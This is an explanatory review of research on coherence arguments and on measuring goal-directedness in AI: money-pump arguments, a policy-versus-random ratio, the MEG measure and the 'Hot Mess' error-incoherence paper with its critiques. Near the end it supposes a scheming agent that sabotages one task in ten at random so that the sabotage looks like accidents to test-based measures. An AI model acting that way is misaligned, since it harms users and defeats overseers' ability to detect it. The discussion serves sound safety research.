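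Suppose a program called Assistant-Bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that Assistant-Bot likes this exact series of purchases. But if it prefers better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently in each decision, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both Assistant-Bot and its developers have a reason to change how it decides.

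Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that will trade one red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It then wastes less, so it gets more of what it already wanted. Becoming more coherent would usually make an agent more goal-directed and would rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

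Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans are still inconsistent after being subject to it for hundreds of thousands of years. It might not affect a creature at all if the creature has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Grace that a stronger argument for coherence wouldn't fill the main gap, because nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a maximizer internally. Grace's argument depends on internal preferences, but a footnote explains these as whatever tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That describes behavior, and is close to describing what it is to have goals. The argument would then show that an agent with weak or conflicting goals tends to pursue them more effectively as it becomes coherent, but not where the goals came from.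 Grace later restated the argument in much this form, with "AI will weakly have goals" as a separate premise, and took Shah to be disputing that premise.

Reinforcement learning discourages wasteful attempts because they earn a lower return. Suppose a developer trains Assistant-Bot on the value of the final membership minus its price. Training will push it to refuse the evening discount after buying the upgrade. It could learn to compare what it gets with what it pays, or to refuse anything called an "off-time deal." Both policies earn the same return until a gym offers the same bad deal under another name.

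### Utility that depends only on outcomes

Shah's construction needs a utility function that depends on the agent's actions. Some readers proposed ruling this out by allowing utility to depend only on resources, or only on the final state of the world. The claim that an agent maximizes utility then excludes some behavior. A lap leaves the toy trader with the same good and less money, so it lowers any utility function that always increases with money. The twitching robot also fails to maximize utility if twitching drains its battery and utility increases with battery charge.

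Shah agrees that such a restriction gives the claim content, but points out that it is an extra assumption, because coherence arguments don't specify what an agent should care about. Grace illustrates this with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only the final state matters, the traveler has been money-pumped for two fares, but the traveler wanted to see Paris. For similar reasons, Shah doubts that utility functions over momentary states of the world can capture everything people value.

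Defining utility only over final states isn't enough on its own, because a utility function that rates every final state equally fits any behavior. Wentworth excluded such functions for this reason. Another commenter noted that if "coherent" just means good at bringing about future outcomes, then coherent behavior is goal-directed by definition.

One reader argued that training supplies the missing assumption, because almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles, so an agent wouldn't keep a preference for circular histories. Another reader replied that this is a good way to complete the argument, as long as people recognize it as a claim about training.

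An outcome reward restricts what the reward can depend on, but not what the trained policy learns to pursue. In the toy trader's first training run, a trader that accepts every swap earns as much as one that swaps only to get something worth more than the fee. The reward depends on outcomes in both cases, but only the second trader's behavior does. Even a policy that pursues an outcome may pursue a different one from the designer's. For example, a reward-seeking agent might aim for a high score instead.

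To find out what a policy has learned, researchers need a measure that separates pursuing an outcome from merely behaving consistently.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider two ways to generate a policy. One is to pick an action at random for each situation. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is close to the best for that reward. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π₀ as

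G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward, then optimize) / P(π₀ | random policy)

A ratio above 1 means the policy more likely came from optimizing something than from chance. Shah's construction doesn't raise the ratio much, because a reward tailored to one robot's twitches is only one of a vast number of rewards the procedure could have picked.

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it can stay or switch. It has four possible policies. Let the reward depend only on which room the robot is in, with a random value for each room. One room will be worth more, so the best policy is to go there and stay:

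| Policy | Chance if picked at random | Chance if picked by optimizing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Go to B and stay | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Switch rooms at every step | 25% | 0% | 0 |

Switching forever, the two-room version of twitching, gets the lowest possible ratio when only rooms can have rewards. If each of the four possible moves (staying in A, going from A to B, and so on) has its own random reward instead, switching forever is the best policy about 29 percent of the time for a very patient robot, and its ratio rises to about 1.17. Using the measure therefore still requires deciding what utility may depend on, as Shah's readers had to.

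Nobody can list every policy in a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that predicts which of the two ways produced a given policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each and gives a policy a probability q of having come from optimization, the ratio is q/(1 − q). For the policy of going to A and staying, q is 2/3, which gives the ratio of 2 in the table.

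Researchers tested a classifier of goal-directed policies on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They found the best policy for a random reward in half of the environments and used random policies in the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less, and they reached states from which more moves were possible. Researchers associate both behaviors with seeking power.

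Xu and Rivera also tried something similar with a language model, Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, scoring either every token (a word or part of a word) or just one random token per sequence, as a stand-in for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier that read the network's internal activity could tell the copies apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that different training leaves a recognizable trace, but it is weak evidence about goals, because both kinds of training taught the model to predict given text and neither rewarded it for outcomes.

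### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. This idea resembles Fernandez's definition. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much attributing a goal improves our predictions.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on its left or its right, equally often. It can see the cheese and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has utility 1, and missing it has utility −1. To predict the mouse without assuming that it is perfect, they give each move d in situation s a probability proportional to

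exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

When β is 0, this predicts a coin toss. As β grows, it predicts that the mouse will almost always go to the cheese. MEG uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, and compares that prediction with pure guessing:

MEG = highest average over β of [log(predicted probability of the actual move) − log(1 / number of moves)]

For a longer task, one adds this up over all the decisions. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80 percent. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

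| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Goes toward it 80 percent of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly consistent, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict its behavior. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always gets it, because reliable avoidance is also evidence of a goal.

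If the utility function were about going left instead of getting cheese, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that every policy without randomness gets the maximum score if utility can depend freely on the policy's own actions, as in Shah's construction. They avoid this by measuring utility over other things, such as the state of the world, but then someone has to choose the right things. If the mouse wants water, a measurement about cheese may miss that. They say that measuring a language model's goals over the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

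When researchers don't know an agent's goal, they can score its behavior against a whole set of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues used both this search and the true reward to score an agent that crosses a windy grid without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell as the agent acted at random more often. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The score from the search stayed high because the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, which fit the goal of reaching those squares in particular.

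They also prove that one can sometimes detect a distant goal without looking far ahead. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

MEG covers only the situations that arise during the measurement, a weakness that matters a great deal for trained agents. For example, suppose two toy traders both accept the two original offers, but one also accepts the losing swap of A for C. Each episode contains one offer, and utility is the value of the final good minus any fee. If only the original offers come up in training, a measurement on the training distribution gives both traders the same score, 0.69. If the losing swap comes up as often as the others, the trader that refuses it still scores 0.69, but the one that accepts it scores 0.06.

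MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how behavior changes when someone intervenes in the environment, or inspecting the network itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two, describing tests that alter the environment in controlled ways and give an agent several goals at once, along with probes of what the network represents.

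### Errors that vary between attempts

Another approach is to look at how an AI fails. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one with no stable goal should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to predict what the failures of very capable AI will look like. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

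error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability s, its average squared error on that test is 1 − s, made up of a bias term of (1 − s)² and a variance of s(1 − s). Here are three models on a task with two tests:

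| Model | Average error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test and always fails the second | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90 percent of the time | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The best model has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes the mix of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although both groups scored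 about equally well.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

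A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. An agent often can't average over several attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, however, and they worry that where a badly chosen reward makes the training objective itself wrong, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

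In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with almost no bias and a tiny variance would count as extremely incoherent even though it made hardly any errors, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

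One of the researchers replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence," and the revised version calls it "error-incoherence." Another of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the paper's substance, arguing that the effect of size is complicated but the effect of length is very robust, and that a model whose rare errors are inconsistent is much safer than one whose errors all serve the same unwanted goal.

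Even the effect of length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the structure of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

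Inconsistent errors don't rule out a consistent goal. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. It passes every test 90 percent of the time, so it has the same error-incoherence, 0.9, as an honest agent that is careless one time in ten. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is right if researchers measure that outcome, but if they measure only which tests pass, the sabotage looks like an accident. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to choose run lengths at random are a harmless example of inconsistent behavior that serves a goal, since varying their choices was the best way to earn their reward.

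The measure also can't detect circular preferences. It needs a right answer for comparison, and a preference between apples and pears has none. Where there is a right answer, an agent whose preferences are consistently circular counts as perfectly coherent. A toy trader that always gives up A for C makes the same mistake on every attempt, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it learned to refuse half the time, it would lose less money, but its error-incoherence would rise to 0.5.

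An outcome reward also doesn't directly favor one kind of error over the other. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first two models in the table receive the same average reward. But only the second model's attempts differ in reward, so a trainer that compares attempts can reinforce the better ones only in that model. Outcome training may therefore correct the mistakes a model makes only sometimes and leave the ones it makes every time.
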